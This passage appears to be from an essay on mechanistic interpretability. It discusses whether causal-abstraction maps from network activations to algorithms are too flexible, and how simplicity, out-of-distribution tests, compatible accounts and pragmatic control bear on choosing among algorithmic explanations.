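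This requirement would exclude the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which can mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing the result into parts. But it would also exclude rotations, because a rotated coordinate can depend on many neurons. Researchers needed a rotation to find the algorithm in the network they trained to compare pairs of shapes. Chalmers suspects his condition is too strict for ordinary computers as well, because a computer with virtual memory may keep the same value in different places at different times. Nobody has yet stated a condition that clearly admits the useful maps and excludes the ones that do the calculation themselves.

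Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection is that a physical state is computational only if someone assigns it an interpretation. Chalmers answers that people may choose which description of a system to use, but whether the system fits that description is objective. The adding network partly supports both views. Nothing in it makes 9 a better label than −9, but if researchers copy the activations unchanged, the claim that the neurons hold b + c fails whatever labels they choose.

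### Ways to narrow the choice

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Later layers can easily use information in linear form, which is some reason to think the network uses what these maps find. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. Yet it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may perform part of the task themselves. They may also miss variables that a network encodes in another way, as some small recurrent networks do, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that no principle settles how flexible a map should be, when a flexible one can find an algorithm that isn't there and a rigid one can miss an algorithm that is. Even simple maps don't guarantee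 a single answer, since Méloux and colleagues matched steps to neurons without any rotation and still found many.

Simplicity is a sensible way to decide which algorithms to test first. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, which makes simplicity some guide to truth. But it is not a reliable guide, because the simplest description of Barman and colleagues' models, that they add, was false. Simplicity also did not single out one of the XOR explanations, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Simplicity would be more useful if researchers measured the complexity of the map from activations to variables as well as that of the algorithm. An algorithm with one variable is short, but if it takes an eight-layer network to find that variable in the activations,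 the whole account is not. Researchers who train probes have proposed several measures of this kind but have not agreed on one.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard against flexible maps, because it can expose a map that has memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the inputs have to be new in a relevant way. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency has changed. Such tests still cannot decide between two accounts that also agree on the new inputs.

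Another response is to accept that several accounts can be true together. Chalmers observes that a computer can run several programs at once, and Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but yield identical predictions. The two accounts of the XOR network are compatible if each is only a claim that certain swaps have certain results. They conflict when someone adds that one of them is *the* algorithm the network uses. This response does not help with the network that treats totals above a billion as 5, because the two accounts of that network predict different answers to a large sum, so at most one of them is true.

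Finally, researchers could judge an account by what they can do with it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and others objected that the swaps found by alignment search may activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. Geiger and colleagues go further, accepting that a network implements an algorithm even if only an unrestricted map connects the two, since the map gives researchers control over the network, at least in principle. But they say that not every implementation explains much. If researchers want to know how a network will handle new inputs or respond to further training, they need an account based on states native to how the network works.

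That qualification is essential because control is easy to achieve. With the right map, a researcher can make even an untrained Pythia model name the right person by setting its activations, but this doesn't help predict what the model does when nobody intervenes. An auditor needs such predictions to know how a model will behave after release. The pragmatic defence therefore works for accounts that have made successful predictions, but only for the kinds of inputs and interventions on which researchers have tested them.

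### Running an algorithm and reading a label

One could conclude that causal accounts escape the regress of interpretations but not underdetermination. The best argument for this view is that both the network and the algorithm can be run, so a false hypothesis about the order of addition fails its test however anyone reads the symbols, and relabeling S changes no prediction. The remaining difficulties lie in choosing among several clearly stated accounts. Researchers know exactly what it means for a network to treat large totals as 5, or to compute XOR from OR and AND, but they can't always tell whether a network does so.

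The best argument against the view is that causal accounts escape the regress only by failing to explain. The statement "copying these forty numbers changes the output from one token to another" leaves little to interpret, but it is hardly more than a record of another observation. People learn something when a researcher adds that the numbers represent *the state that contains the city*, but they then have to decide whether "state" includes Washington, D.C., much as readers of "names of days" had to decide whether that phrase included "Black Friday".

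This objection is right about labels but not about algorithms. "S = a + b, output = S + c" covers all 1,000 inputs to the adding network and shows how the answer depends on an intermediate result. A computer can apply it whatever S is called. In the Dallas case, researchers could replace the word "state" with a table that lists the intended value for every city, including Washington. But nobody can write such a table for most of what language models do, just as many features have no short program. A causal hypothesis about "the model deciding to soften bad news" therefore has to be partly in English. The replies to the regress apply to that English too, but a researcher testing the hypothesis must still say which outputs count as softening.

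More tests can resolve underdetermination about how a network will respond to a particular input or intervention, because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment they like. But more tests of the same kind would not have narrowed the two XOR algorithms to one, because both already had perfect interchange accuracy. The open question in such a case is which maps and interventions should count when someone claims that a network carries out an algorithm. Researchers can make that choice explicit by specifying both before they run the tests.
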